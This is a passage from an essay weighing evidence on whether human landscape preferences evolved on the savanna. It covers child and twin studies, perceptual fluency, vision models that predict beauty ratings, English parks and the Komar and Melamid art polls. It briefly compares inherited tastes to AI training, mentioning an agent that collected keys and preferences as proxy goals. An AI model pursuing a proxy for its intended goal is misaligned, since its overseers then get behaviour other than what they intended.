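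More recently, Zheng and colleagues studied recovery from stress by giving 98 undergraduates at a Chinese university an English test that was deliberately too hard. Some then sat quietly, while others viewed pictures of eight kinds of landscape for a minute each, with a minute's rest after each. Participants rated the water and forest scenes as the most restorative. Heart rates fell by an average of 4.3 beats per minute after the water scene, against 0.9 in the group that sat quietly. Systolic blood pressure fell most after the forest scene, by 9.1 points against 3.7.

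The heart-rate result is less convincing than it sounds. Eight pictures and three physical measurements gave 24 possible comparisons with the quiet group, and about one of them would be expected to be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Six were significant, so the pictures as a whole probably had some effect, but only one of the six involved water. Each landscape was also shown in just one picture, so the study can't show whether the water was relaxing or the photograph was simply pleasant.

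Comparing water with something else in the same place avoids part of this problem. Coss's research group measured blood pressure and heart rate while people looked at water and at the ground beside it. Both fell briefly when people looked at the water, and they reported feeling more relaxed. The group connects this with the relief that finding water would have promised hominins, for whom dehydration was a serious danger as lakes shrank and grassland spread. This is plausible, but water also moves, reflects light and reminds people of holidays, so a calming effect alone does not show that the response is inherited.

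If selection did produce the taste for views of water, the taste is for an appearance that only roughly indicates drinking water. People pay for sea views, even though seawater is undrinkable. Coasts offer food, so an evolutionary explanation can also account for this preference, but one based on thirst alone would not have predicted it.

A liking for water is not evidence that the preference evolved on the savanna, since people needed water everywhere. To connect the two, researchers would have to show a more specific preference, such as one for dry-country water holes over forest streams.

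Coss has also proposed that people are attracted to glossy and sparkling objects because their surfaces look wet. Coss and colleagues found that shiny finishes attracted infants and toddlers, who put many things in their mouths. Very young children are a sensible group to test because they have had little time to learn that gloss is fashionable or expensive. Coss has warned that the attraction may draw toddlers to ponds in which they could drown or to plastic bags that could suffocate them.

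If Coss is right, a shiny plastic bag is an example of an old cue appearing where the benefit is missing. The child behaves competently, but there is nothing to drink and a risk of harm. Gloss has other attractions, though. Its highlights are bright and shift as a child moves, which would catch the eye even if water had never mattered, and a smooth surface may feel good in the mouth. Ripe fruit can be glossy too. Comparing shiny objects with matt ones cannot separate these explanations, so researchers would need surfaces that are equally bright, smooth and eye-catching but differ in how wet they look.

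## Inherited, learned or a by-product of vision

Many people like water, broad trees and a mixture of open ground and shelter, but a preference can be widespread without being inherited. Nearly all adults are wary of fire, for example, but they could have learned this by touching something hot. Even an inherited feature may be a side effect of something else. Blood is red because it contains haemoglobin, which selection favoured for carrying oxygen, not for its colour.

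The comparison with AI training holds only if selection favoured a landscape preference because it led people to good places to live. A shared preference could instead come from learning or from the way human eyes process images.

### Infants and children

Adults usually prefer pictures of nature to pictures of cities, but young children may not. In *The gradual development of the preference for natural environments*, Meidenbauer, Stenfors and colleagues (2019) asked children aged 4 to 11 to rank pictures of both. The children clearly preferred the cities, though older children chose nature more often than younger ones. The study included 239 children and 167 adults, according to the World Economic Forum (2019).

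In the ranking task, each child saw four pictures at a time on a tablet and dragged them into order between a frowning face and a smiling one (Meidenbauer, Stenfors and colleagues, 2019, *A tablet-based task for assessing environmental preferences in children and adults*). In a pilot study, children aged about four had struggled to rate single pictures on a scale but could compare several and say which they liked more.

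A separate group of adults had already rated the pictures from 1 to 7. Each set contained five nature pictures and five urban ones, and four of the nature pictures had an urban partner that the adults liked about equally. The remaining two pictures were not matched. In one set, the unmatched nature picture averaged 6.31 and the unmatched urban picture 2.09. The children preferred the urban pictures even though the adults had rated that set's nature pictures higher on average (4.63 against 3.77).

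This result is evidence against a liking for nature that is evident from early childhood, but it does not show how the liking develops. Children with more greenery near their homes and schools liked nature no more than other children did, so having greenery nearby does not seem to be enough to produce the liking. Older children's choices resembled their parents' more than younger children's did, which may mean that children learn the liking from their parents. But the resemblance could also be genetic, since some inherited similarities become visible only as children grow up.

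Someone who thinks the taste is inherited can reply that many inherited traits appear late, as beards do. This is reasonable, but it weakens another argument for the savanna hypothesis. Balling and Falk took their youngest subjects' strong preference for savanna as evidence that it was innate. If early and late preferences both count as support, age is not evidence either way until someone predicts when the preference should appear.

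A better reply is that the two studies tested different preferences. A child could like savanna more than any other wild landscape and still prefer a city street to all of them. The Chicago team's result is therefore stronger evidence against a general love of nature than against the savanna hypothesis.

Infants have had even less time to learn, but they cannot rank pictures, so researchers measure how long they look at each one. In *The edge orientation entropy of natural scenes*, McAdams, Svobodova and colleagues (2025) showed 26 infants aged 4 to 9 months pairs of grey photographs of building fronts. The infants looked longer at the buildings that a separate group of adults had rated as more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.78.

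The researchers also measured how evenly the edges in each picture were spread across different directions. They sorted the edges into 24 directions and calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of edges in direction i. H is 1 if the edges split equally between two directions, and reaches its maximum of about 4.58 if all 24 are equally common. A plain modern office block scores low because most of its edges are horizontal or vertical, while an ornate Renaissance facade scores higher. The correlation between this measure and infants' looking times was 0.85.

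Evenly spread edges are also typical of natural scenes and faces, so the infants' visual systems may favour images with this property. That supports a by-product account more than an inherited taste for habitats, because a carved façade offers no food or water. But infants may look at something because it is striking rather than because they like it, and McAdams and colleagues describe the result as a sensory bias. The bias could also be partly learned, since even a four-month-old has spent weeks looking at faces.

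Landscape paintings give a similar result. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences* compared how long infants looked at 40 Van Gogh landscapes with how adults judged them. Simple properties such as colour saturation, contrast and the density of edges partly accounted for which paintings the infants preferred, so the infants may have preferred them without recognizing a field or a tree.

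### Familiarity and early surroundings

People often come to like things by seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Lyons argued in 1983 that landscape preferences change over a lifetime with age and place of residence. Lyons's American subjects showed no special liking for savanna, and Lyons reported that people tended to like familiar vegetation best. Some of the age differences could reflect differences between generations rather than the effects of ageing.

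Sonnenfeld's 1967 Arctic study is useful here because some participants had moved. Outsiders who worked in Alaska still liked vegetation more than the Inuit did, which suggests that their tastes depended more on where they came from than on where they were. But they may not have stayed long enough for their tastes to change, and they did not depend on the land as Inuit hunters did.

Interviews with American adults, reported in *Implications of disparities in social and built environment antecedents*, also suggest that the places people knew early in life permanently shaped their idea of nature. People at two inland sites repeatedly said they longed for water. They may have been missing the coasts of their childhood, but an inherited liking for water would produce the same longing.

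Familiarity cannot fully explain these preferences, because it does not predict the favourite landscapes of the Nigerians near the rainforest, the Caatinga residents or the Swedish students.

People's landscape preferences may be shaped by where they grew up. In many insects, fish, amphibians, birds and mammals, the habitat in which an animal grows up affects the habitat it later chooses. Ecologists call this natal habitat preference induction. Female cuckoos, for example, remember the vegetation around the nest in which they hatched and look for similar vegetation when they are ready to lay. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and most of their host species keep to particular habitats, so this helps them find suitable hosts.

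Selection could favour such a rule because an animal that has survived to adulthood has some evidence that its home was a good one. Suppose that half of all habitats are good, and that 80% of the young survive in good habitats but only 40% in bad ones. The probability that a survivor grew up in a good habitat is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

A survivor that looks for somewhere similar will therefore do better than one that chooses at random. The rule still works when the climate changes, because each generation learns from its own surroundings.

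If humans inherited a rule like this, selection would have given them a way of acquiring a taste rather than the taste itself. People raised in rainforest and people raised on steppe could then have the same inheritance and prefer different landscapes. A child who grew up among tower blocks might come to feel at home there because the rule was working normally in a new setting, not because a love of grassland had been distorted.

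The human evidence for such a rule is weak. The rule predicts that children who live near more greenery will like nature more, but the Chicago team did not find this. The results from Nigeria and the Caatinga also count against a strict version. A looser version, in which early experience adjusts an inherited liking for water or greenery, could be consistent with all these findings but would be much harder to test. *Biophilia in Italian preschool children* similarly describes the attraction to living things as hereditary but dependent on actual experience with nature.

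### What twin studies measure

Researchers compare twins to estimate how much genetic differences contribute to differences between people. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than non-identical twins, and both kinds have equally similar surroundings, genes probably account for the extra similarity.

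The simplest version of the calculation divides the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part due to genetic differences, C is the part due to surroundings that twins share, such as their parents' home, and E is everything else, including errors in measurement. The correlation between identical twins is then A + C, and the correlation between non-identical twins is A/2 + C. Subtracting one from the other gives

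A = 2 × (identical correlation − non-identical correlation)

If the correlations were 0.5 and 0.3, A would be 0.4, C would be 0.1 and E would be 0.5. Researchers call A the heritability of the trait.

Chang, Cox and colleagues (2022), in *People’s desire to be in nature and how they experience it*, used a fuller version of this method on 1,153 pairs of British twins. The twins answered six questions about how familiar they were with nature, how comfortable they felt in it and how much they wanted to be there. Heritability was 46% for their scores (95% confidence interval 26% to 67%) and 48% for how often they visited parks and other public natural spaces.

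Heritability describes differences between people in a particular population at a particular time, so these numbers do not mean that genes produce 46% of a person's love of nature. If every twin in the study had grown 20% fonder of nature over the years, the average would have risen while the heritability stayed the same. For this reason, Chang and colleagues see no necessary conflict with the study of children in Chicago, which measured how average preferences differ with age.

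Heritability also cannot show that a trait is an adaptation, meaning that selection favoured it for what it did. Genes give humans ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because nearly everyone has ten and many of the exceptions come from accidents. A taste for savanna that every human inherited equally would likewise have a heritability near zero. Conversely, school performance can be highly heritable, although nobody thinks selection favoured it.

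The twin study therefore does little to support or weaken the savanna hypothesis. It does make lasting parental influence look less important, since the twins' shared surroundings explained almost none of the variation in their desire to be in nature. But the twins were 60 years old on average, and their parents may have influenced them more when they were children. *Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience*, a review of how families pass on contact with nature, reports that evidence for genetic influences on such traits is emerging but still limited.

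The questionnaire had no questions about savannas, forests or any other particular scene. Identical twins may also agree more closely about what counts as nature, which would raise the estimate even if they did not like nature equally. If identical twins have more similar surroundings than non-identical twins do, the genetic contribution would also look larger than it is.

Where the twins lived is more relevant to habitat choice than their opinions. Genetic differences explained almost none of the variation in how urban their home districts were, while shared surroundings explained 39%. If genes affected people's taste for nature strongly enough to determine where they settled, we would expect genetic differences to explain more of that variation. But money and jobs may have stopped people from acting on their taste, and the district is a crude measure, since a house beside a park may share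 a postcode district with flats beside a motorway.

### Liking what is easy to see

Perceptual fluency is how easily people process an image. According to the perceptual fluency account, easy processing feels slightly pleasant, and people attribute the pleasure to what they are looking at. Yannick Joye and Agnes van den Berg proposed this account in their 2011 paper *Is Love for Green in Our Genes?* as a simpler alternative to Ulrich's view that natural scenes relieve stress through an inherited emotional response.

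Natural scenes might be easier to process because they repeat themselves at different scales. A branch looks rather like a small tree, so a viewer who has seen the whole tree can partly predict the branch. Researchers measure one form of this regularity by separating a picture into broad and fine patterns of light and dark. In natural scenes, the strength (or power) of the patterns falls steadily as they get finer, roughly as

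power ∝ 1 / frequency^2.2

where a higher frequency means a finer pattern. Each doubling of frequency reduces the power by a factor of about 4.6, whether the patterns are as broad as hills or as fine as leaves. Urban scenes tend to follow a different slope.

The fluency account also avoids a problem for theories of inherited taste. Plants grew almost everywhere our ancestors lived, so feeling good at the sight of any vegetation would not have helped them much in choosing between places. Fluency requires only a visual system that handles natural patterns well, whether because of selection or practice in infancy, so it need not have helped anyone choose a place.

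Menzel and Reese (2021), in *Implicit Associations With Nature and Urban Environments*, tested the fluency account by scrambling photographs. They kept the colours and the strengths of the broad and fine patterns but randomized where the patterns appeared, which made the scenes unrecognizable. If fluency depends on these simple properties, people should still favour the scrambled nature pictures over the scrambled city ones.

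The researchers used the same kind of timed sorting task that Echeverri and colleagues used with biomes. People associated the original nature pictures with good things, positive mood and recovery from stress. In the scrambled pictures, the simple properties contributed somewhat to associations with good and bad, but had little or no effect on associations with mood and stress. People had to recognize the place for the positive associations to appear.

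This is fairly strong evidence that simple visual properties are not enough to explain the preference for nature. It does not rule out fluency, because scrambling also destroys edges and some of the repetition that is supposed to make nature easy to process. Menzel and Reese also describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred nature to cities even in scrambled grey pictures, but it used only four pictures of each.

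A study of art also suggests that recognition matters. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Effects of hue and orientation on naturalness and preference*, showed 36 Chinese art students pictures of artworks, some upside down or in unnatural colours. Average liking for pictures of recognizable objects fell from 3.30 to 2.71 on a five-point scale when the pictures were both upside down and unnaturally coloured. The same changes made almost no difference to liking for abstract pictures. People may like objects to look as they usually do because they have often seen them that way, because such objects are typical of their kind, or because they are easier to process, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

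Some of the results on biomes are also hard to explain by fluency. Sand dunes are smooth and simple, so they should be easy to process, but people in most samples rank desert at or near the bottom. An evolutionary account explains this easily, because deserts have little water. Fluency could still explain the low ranking if people who rarely see deserts find them harder to process, but much of that explanation would rest on familiarity.

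Joye and De Block (2011), in *'Nature and I are Two'*, argue that Wilson's broader idea of biophilia is open to conflicting interpretations, that other hypotheses can often explain the evidence for its clearer versions, and that the evolutionary reasoning behind it is often unclear and sometimes wrong. The strong form of the savanna hypothesis is less open to conflicting interpretations, but the objection about other hypotheses applies fully to it.

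Peter Kahn had raised related concerns in *Developmental Psychology and the Biophilia Hypothesis* (1997). He asked how dislike of nature fits into biophilia and whether any evidence could count against the idea. He still thought the idea was valuable, but wanted more evidence about how children's relationship with nature develops.

### Predicting taste with machines that need no habitat

Computer vision models don't need food or shelter, but researchers can use them to predict which scenes people will find beautiful. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 such models. Most had learned to recognize objects or to find patterns in unlabelled photographs, and the researchers did not train any of them to judge beauty.

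The researchers gave each model photographs and recorded the numbers it computed internally for each one. They then used linear regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict people's average rating of a photograph. They fitted the regression to all the photographs except one, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph.

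In a set of 900 photographs, the average correlation between predicted and actual beauty ratings was 0.746 for 72 object-recognition models. People's ratings contain some noise, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. Dividing the squared correlation by the squared reliability of the ratings adjusts for this:

0.746² / 0.989² ≈ 0.57

The average model therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation that any model could have explained. The best model trained only on vision tasks reached 73%, averaged over ratings of beauty, pleasantness and emotional intensity.

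Beauty ratings were among the easiest to predict for landscapes, with an average correlation of about 0.76, compared with 0.45 for art. Much of the difference is probably because people agree more about landscapes. One person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the rest of the group's for landscapes, but only 0.28 for art.

Models with random internal settings did much worse than trained ones. Models trained on unlabelled photographs did about as well as those trained to name objects. Conwell and colleagues conclude that people's feelings about what they see may depend heavily on what their visual systems have learned from experience. If so, a person may not need a specialized, inherited savanna detector to recognize an attractive landscape.

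But the liking came from the human ratings that the researchers used to fit the regression, not from the models. Suppose that people inherited a love of water. A spreadsheet recording how much water each photograph contained would predict their ratings quite well, though it has no liking for water. A vision model can predict ratings in the same way if its internal numbers encode water, trees and open ground.

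In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) call the underlying logic "representational sufficiency". If a simple formula can accurately predict people's ratings from a model's internal numbers, the brain need not use anything more sophisticated to produce those ratings. Accurate predictions do not show that the brain uses the same process, or explain why people like one scene more than another.

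The same paper gives reason to suspect that a scene's contents matter. Short captions written by software explained 39% of the explainable variation in beauty ratings, and the best combination of captions and language model explained nearly 60%. A caption such as "a lake surrounded by trees" omits most visual detail but includes the features that evolutionary theories are about. The photographs showed people, animals and objects as well as landscapes, so we can't tell how much those features contributed.

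Brain recordings provide a more direct check on whether models that predict people's ratings process scenes as people do. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, used scalp recordings of electrical activity from 63 adults as they viewed and rated streets in Berlin. They tested whether pairs of streets that produced similar brain responses also had similar representations in the models.

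The models predicted ratings of the streets with correlations of up to 0.87. But the model that best matched the brain responses reached only 51% of the level set by the agreement between participants, and the model that best predicted the ratings was among the worst at matching brain responses. Scalp recordings miss much of what the brain does, so they could have missed a closer resemblance. Still, the result shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

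Models that match human ratings in one setting can also give different results from each other in another. In *Projecting Beauty*, Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues (2026) fitted predictors to ratings of photographs and then applied them to three-dimensional scans of historic buildings and streets. Predictors that had done well on photographs rated different parts of the buildings as beautiful. As with the agent that collected keys, good performance in the original setting had not determined what each predictor would respond to elsewhere.

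The results with vision models are therefore compatible with a landscape preference that is inherited, learned or a by-product of vision. They do simplify the evolutionary account in one respect, because if ordinary visual learning already distinguishes water from sand and woods from grassland, selection would have needed only to add a liking for some of these features.

### Attractive nature and ugly streets

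Another objection is that many studies compare attractive natural scenes with ugly urban ones. Besson's *In Defense of Cities* makes this point after reviewing Ulrich's work and 20 other studies. In a 1979 experiment by Ulrich, the urban pictures showed commercial and industrial areas, with no homes, places of worship or people. The absence of people can make a shopping street look abandoned, though it is normal in a forest.

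Cities do better in studies that take people to real places. Besson reports that people in these studies find cafés, historic districts and busy public squares attractive and restful, whereas nature almost always rates higher than cities in studies that use pictures. People may also have learned from paintings, postcards and holiday photographs to judge nature by how it looks in a picture, while much of a city's appeal comes from its sounds, its smells and the people in it.

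A poor range of pictures can even reverse a result. In *Aesthetics without Semantics*, Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) argue that most collections of rated images contain too few ugly ones. They built a more balanced collection of 10,426 images, mostly of natural things such as rocks, trees and water, and had 100 people rate each image. Adding ugly images to a set of mainly beautiful ones could change or reverse the relationship between a visual property and people's ratings. For example, if people like moderate complexity best, ratings will rise with complexity in a set of simple pictures and fall with it in a set of cluttered ones.

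In *Evolution, Terror Management Theory, and Humans' Relationship with Nature*, Vinocour (2011) asked 98 American undergraduates to rate photographs of natural, built and mixed settings. They found the built settings most attractive. Students with happier memories of the outdoors gave the natural photographs higher ratings. Like the children's rankings, these results are better evidence against the idea that people always prefer nature than against the savanna hypothesis, though Vinocour considers them evidence against that hypothesis.

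Besson's complaint about ugly streets also does not apply to studies that compare only natural landscapes, though those studies have their own problems with the choice of pictures. The ugliness of a street also cannot explain why planting trees improves it. Besson cites a study in which people thought that trees would improve the look of an ugly, barren highway corridor. The road is equally ugly in both versions, so the trees must account for the difference. But the trees may also suggest that somebody looks after the place, which people could like without any inherited taste for trees.

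Another way to make the comparison fairer is to use natural and urban scenes that people like equally. *The Role of Preference in the Affective and Cognitive Benefits of Nature* (Meidenbauer, 2020) did this to test whether nature has a special effect on mood. Nearly all of the short-term benefit came from looking at something attractive. This weakens arguments for an inherited response that rely on nature's effect on mood. But matching the scenes removes the difference in liking that an evolutionary theory has to explain, so the experiments do not show why people like nature.

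### Observations that would separate the accounts

People who moved between landscapes would provide a good test of these accounts, as would pictures that differ in only one property. The table gives each account's simplest prediction.

| Test | Inherited taste for habitats | Inherited rule for learning in childhood | Learning throughout life | Perceptual fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who grew up in one landscape and then moved to another | They like the same landscapes as everyone else | They prefer the landscape of their childhood | They come to prefer their new surroundings | They prefer whichever landscape is easier to process |
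| The same meadow in green and in brown, equally easy to see | People everywhere prefer green | People prefer the colour they grew up with | People prefer the colour they have seen most or learned to value | People like both equally |
| Grey pictures scrambled beyond recognition | No preference for nature | No preference for nature | No preference for nature | A preference for nature remains |

Studying adopted children could help explain why older children's tastes in landscape resemble their parents'. The home probably matters if adopted children share their adoptive parents' tastes, while genes probably matter if they resemble their biological parents instead. Researchers would need to ask about particular landscapes, because someone who loves open grassland and someone who loves dense forest could both say they enjoy nature.

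Different accounts may be right about different features. People might inherit a liking for water, learn to like the woods near their homes and enjoy intricate branches because their repeated pattern is easy to process. They would then rate a photograph of a wooded lake highly for all three reasons, but only the liking for water would be a proxy goal that selection had favoured.

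## Parks, paintings and places no ancestor lived in

What people build, buy and visit is better evidence of what they want than how they rate photographs. It is also the most direct human evidence on whether an old taste persists in a distorted but recognizable form, because gardeners and painters can make scenes that no ancestor could have seen. But they also copy one another, so features their work has in common may come from imitation rather than an evolved preference.

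### English parkland and its copies

The parks that best fit the savanna hypothesis descend largely from the work of Lancelot "Capability" Brown, an eighteenth-century gardener. He replaced the walls, canals, avenues and clipped hedges of English estates with grass, clumps of trees and winding lakes. Ridley, in *Our favourite landscapes echo our past habitat*, counts 280 commissions covering some 120,000 acres. Parks from Dubai to Sydney now imitate the style, and Frederick Law Olmsted consciously followed it in Central Park.

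Ridley is drawn to the evolutionary explanation but also describes a good rival to it, in which Brown learned his taste from paintings and the countryside of his childhood. When Brown started work at Stowe in the 1740s, Londoners could buy prints of 44 landscapes by Claude Lorrain, who painted scenes from Virgil. The garden at Stourhead, which Brown didn't design, is little more than a copy of a Claude. Brown had also walked to school across open grassland dotted with trees. An inherited taste might still explain why English buyers liked Claude's scenes. But if Olmsted was copying Brown, and Brown was copying Claude, then Central Park and Stowe are closer to one observation than to two.

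Rich families had paid for the straight avenues and terraces that Brown destroyed, and they had presumably inherited the same tastes as the grandchildren who had them removed. Not everyone liked the new style. First Things' *Repton and Romanticism* quotes a 1794 poem in which Richard Payne Knight calls such scenery "dull and bare" and prays for the return of the mossy terraces and the maze. If the English did inherit a taste for parkland, it was weak enough for fashion to override it for generations.

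English parks only partly meet the second of the three conditions, that the setting has changed in a way that matters. The owners did not depend on the lake for water, but the deer and cattle were still food. Whether the parks look like a distorted old taste or ordinary learning depends on whether the taste is inherited.

### Repton's before-and-after drawings

Humphry Repton adopted much of Brown's style, and his Red Books, the bound volumes in which he presented proposals to clients, allow a better comparison. Heritage Calling's *The Life and Landscapes of Humphry Repton* (2018) describes how he painted the existing scene on a paper flap, which the client lifted to see the proposed scene underneath.

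According to Ridley, Orians and Heerwagen compared the two versions and found that Repton generally opened up wider views, planted clumps of trees on hilltops or near water, and added water and herds of cattle, sheep or deer. Both pictures show the same piece of land, so the differences between them reflect what Repton thought a client would pay for rather than the local soil and terrain.

The philosopher Stephen Davies reports two similar comparisons in *The Artful Species*. John Constable's finished paintings have more water, animals, people and places of refuge than his sketches of the same scenes, and he sometimes opened the view to the horizon. Residents of a housing project that Le Corbusier designed in 1920–21 added plants and more sheltered spots to its stark buildings. The housing project is perhaps the more interesting case, because its residents were changing a fashionable design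 to suit themselves.

Repton's changes are hard to score. He removed some trees, which he called undrawing the curtains, and planted others to hide service buildings and boundaries (Beresford, 2019, *The Art of Concealment and the Concealment of Art*). In Appleton's terms, removing a tree adds prospect and planting one adds refuge, so almost any change to the trees counts as support for the theory. Yet Repton probably hid the service buildings more for reasons of social rank than for protection from predators. A stricter test would state beforehand what tree density people prefer, then check whether he thinned denser sites and planted sparser ones.

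Humphry Repton wanted to know why fashions in gardening change. His Woburn Red Book of 1805, which has ninety pages and 47 drawings, sets out a theory of changing taste that he published more fully the next year (Laird 2019, *Humphry Repton at Woburn Abbey, Bedfordshire*).

A more specific prediction is that paintings of sunset should contain more signs of refuge than paintings of sunrise, because people need shelter more at nightfall than at dawn. Davies reports that sunset paintings do have more lighted buildings with smoking chimneys, and that the people in them are closer to shelter. However, people light lamps and walk home at dusk, so a painter who simply recorded an ordinary evening would produce the same difference.

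### Golf courses and desert lawns

Appleton called golf "a parody of primitive environmental experience". But if Ridley is right that golf course designers nearly always imitate Brown unconsciously, the courses are further copies of his landscapes and add little independent evidence of an evolved preference. Designers also use ponds as hazards, so many courses would have water even if nobody enjoyed looking at it.

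Lawns in desert cities such as Phoenix and Dubai look like one of the clearest human examples of a proxy goal that no longer brings its original benefit. Greenness used to indicate water, but these lawns use water up, because they stay green only if someone keeps watering them. Since the grass is also greener and smoother than any wild pasture, it may work as a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

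This case doesn't rule out relearning, though. Many of the people who planted these lawns came from wetter places where lawns were normal, or bought houses from developers who assumed that buyers wanted lawns. Homesickness for a place like Ohio and an inherited love of greenness would both lead people to water their lawns.

Older desert gardens are less open to this objection. Persian gardeners laid out water channels and shade trees many centuries before there were English parks to copy, so a wish for water and greenery in dry country does not depend on Brown. But they ran the water in straight channels and walled the garden, which shut out the long view. That design fits the greenery hypothesis, or a simple liking for water, better than it fits a taste for savanna. The preference may not be a distortion either, because shade and running water make a hot place more bearable, so a Persian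 garden still provided much of the benefit its appearance suggested.

### The most wanted painting

In late 1993, the Russian émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid commissioned an opinion poll to find out what Americans want in art. Pollsters telephoned 1,001 adults and asked about colours, subjects, seasons and brush-strokes. The artists then combined the most popular answers in a single picture, *America's Most Wanted*. Dissanayake (1998), in *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste*, describes it as a largely blue landscape with water, distant hills, a few trees in the foreground, children, two deer, George Washington and a yawning hippopotamus. Polls in nine other countries, including Kenya, China and Iceland, led to paintings that differed only in small details.

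The philosopher Denis Dutton opened his book *The Art Instinct* with these polls. According to *The Peacock Problem*, Alexander Nehamas's review in The American Scholar, Dutton took the paintings as a sign of longing for the savannas and woodlands of East Africa. Dissanayake also noticed that the American picture closely matched the features Orians and Heerwagen had listed, although she thinks that art evolved to hold social groups together and that studies of preferences reveal little about it. As far as she could tell, nobody involved in the survey knew of that research. In a reply to a reader on the Dia Center for the Arts website, the artists wrote that they had expected American taste to be diverse.

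So nobody rigged the polls in favour of the savanna. They were still poorly suited to detecting a taste for it. Pollsters offered Americans five kinds of outdoor scene, and Dia Center for the Arts' *List of USA Survey Results* gives the answers:

| Outdoor scene | Share of Americans who found it most appealing |
|---|---|
| Lakes, rivers and oceans | 49% |
| Forests | 19% |
| Fields and rural scenes | 18% |
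| Houses and buildings | 5% |
| City | 3% |

For a random sample of 1,001 people, the 95% margin of error on the first figure is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,001) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain the popularity of water, although the category includes oceans, which nobody can drink. But grassland with scattered trees was not on the list. The nearest option, fields and rural scenes, did about as well as forests. A person who loved savanna and a person who loved wheat would have given the same answer.

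Polling methods also varied between countries. Danish interviewers reached 505 people by telephone, a success rate of 62%, and asked about colour differently (Dia Center for the Arts, *Denmark*). The Turkish poll used 400 face-to-face interviews, all in Istanbul (Dia Center for the Arts, *Turkey's Most Wanted*), so it left out the people whose surroundings least resembled a modern city.

The answers varied more than the paintings suggest. Melamid said that only the Chinese clearly preferred domestic animals, but Davies points out that domestic animals were slightly more popular than wild ones in the combined results, by 30% to 26%. In the United States, 51% preferred wild animals and 27% preferred domestic ones. The paintings look alike partly because Komar and Melamid painted all of them and decided how to arrange the things respondents said they wanted.

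Nobody in the polls said they wanted the finished picture. Arthur Danto, a philosopher and art critic, could not imagine anyone enjoying *America's Most Wanted*. "Conjunction can be displeasing even if the conjuncts are pleasing," he wrote in an essay quoted in The Irish Times' *All in the best possible taste*. Someone can like wild animals and admire George Washington without wanting to see them together beside a lake.

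In a later survey, which Nehamas says Dutton does not mention, the Dutch most wanted an abstract painting and least wanted a domestic scene containing many features of the other countries' favourite landscapes. One exception in eleven countries only slightly weakens the claim that many people like pictures of water, but it is harder to reconcile with a universal taste in pictures that evolved in the Pleistocene. Dutch art education may have overridden such a taste, but then art education could also have produced the taste elsewhere.

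### What the calendars taught

Danto argued instead that the agreement came from the international calendar trade, which had taught people everywhere to expect art to look like European landscape painting. Kenyans had chosen a scene that looked more like upstate New York than Kenya, and most of them had calendars at home.

Dutton replied that this still doesn't explain why calendars look so similar. In his view, printers had discovered an existing taste by selling whatever customers would buy. Prospect's *Can evolution explain aesthetics?* is closer to Danto's position, suggesting that the shared preference might have come from societies exchanging pictures for thousands of years. Its reviewer also accuses Dutton of confusing landscapes with pictures of landscapes, since people who like paintings of hills may not like hills themselves.

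Dutton's reply is a good one, but it holds only if buyers had a real choice. A printer who sells one lake scene in thirty countries saves money on artwork, and a family that sees the scene every morning for a year may grow fond of it. Both could be true at once. Sales records from the first years in which foreign calendars reached a country would help to show whether the taste came before the calendars. If lakes outsold streets and saints from the start, it probably did. If their lead grew slowly as more families owned calendars, Danto's account would be more plausible.

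The polls meet only one condition for testing how old tastes carry over to new settings, which is that the setting has changed. A picture of a lake supplies no water, so wanting one on the wall could well be a distorted form of wanting to live by a lake. Calendars could equally have given people a taste they would never otherwise have had.

### Mountains, deserts and ice

Admiration for mountains is harder to explain as an inherited taste. In *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory* (1959), the literary scholar Marjorie Hope Nicolson traced how English writers stopped describing mountains as warts and blisters on the face of the earth and began to admire them, mostly between the late seventeenth century and the early nineteenth. Nicolson attributed much of the change to new ideas in astronomy, geology and theology, which led people to transfer some of their awe of God to vast landscapes. Davies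 describes a similar sequence for wild land in general. People had regularly found it ugly and frightening, then the eighteenth-century British sought out the picturesque, and later the Romantics admired rugged country as sublime.

A century or so is four or five generations, far too short for selection to have turned dread into love across a whole society. People must have learned something that changed their response, so this looks like the fourth outcome, in which new learning replaces an old taste.

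An inherited taste could still explain why people came to enjoy mountains. A mountain offers a magnificent view, but also cold, falls and little to eat. As roads and inns improved, visitors could have the view without much of the danger, so they might have begun to enjoy themselves even with the same inherited likes and fears as their great-grandparents. Davies similarly argues that people now find nature in general calming because they are usually insulated from its dangers. On this account, the taste has persisted and only the circumstances have changed, as Sotala would expect.

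The two explanations make different predictions about who first came to admire mountains. If safety mattered most, it should have been travellers on the improved roads, whereas if ideas mattered most, readers in London who had never seen an Alp should have come to admire mountains at about the same time as the travellers. The evidence comes mainly from people who wrote books, so we know little about the views of others, such as shepherds, who may have liked mountains all along or never come to like them.

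Deserts and ice seem to fit an inherited taste for parkland even less well. Survey participants in most samples ranked desert at or near the bottom, yet tourists pay to see the Sahara and Antarctica. This is not quite a contradiction, because tourists bring supplies and rarely plan to stay, whereas selection is supposed to have favoured a taste for good places to live.

A more serious problem is that humans have lived in deserts, tundra and dense tropical forest for thousands of years. Davies thinks adults generally come to prefer the landscapes they know, although the survey evidence is mixed. He says the dry country of northern Australia would kill him within days, but an Aboriginal woman might see it very differently because she can find food and water there that he would miss.

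If she likes the place because she knows what it provides, her taste depends on those benefits rather than on a fixed set of cues. This is the first outcome, in which a taste transfers intact, and a desert lawn is the opposite case. Davies concludes from cases like this, and from Potts's work on unstable ancestral climates, that humans adapted to variety rather than to any one habitat, though he still allows for a baseline liking for places that offer food, water and shelter. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it leaves little basis for calling a park in Dubai a distortion of an evolved preference.

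### Landscapes in space

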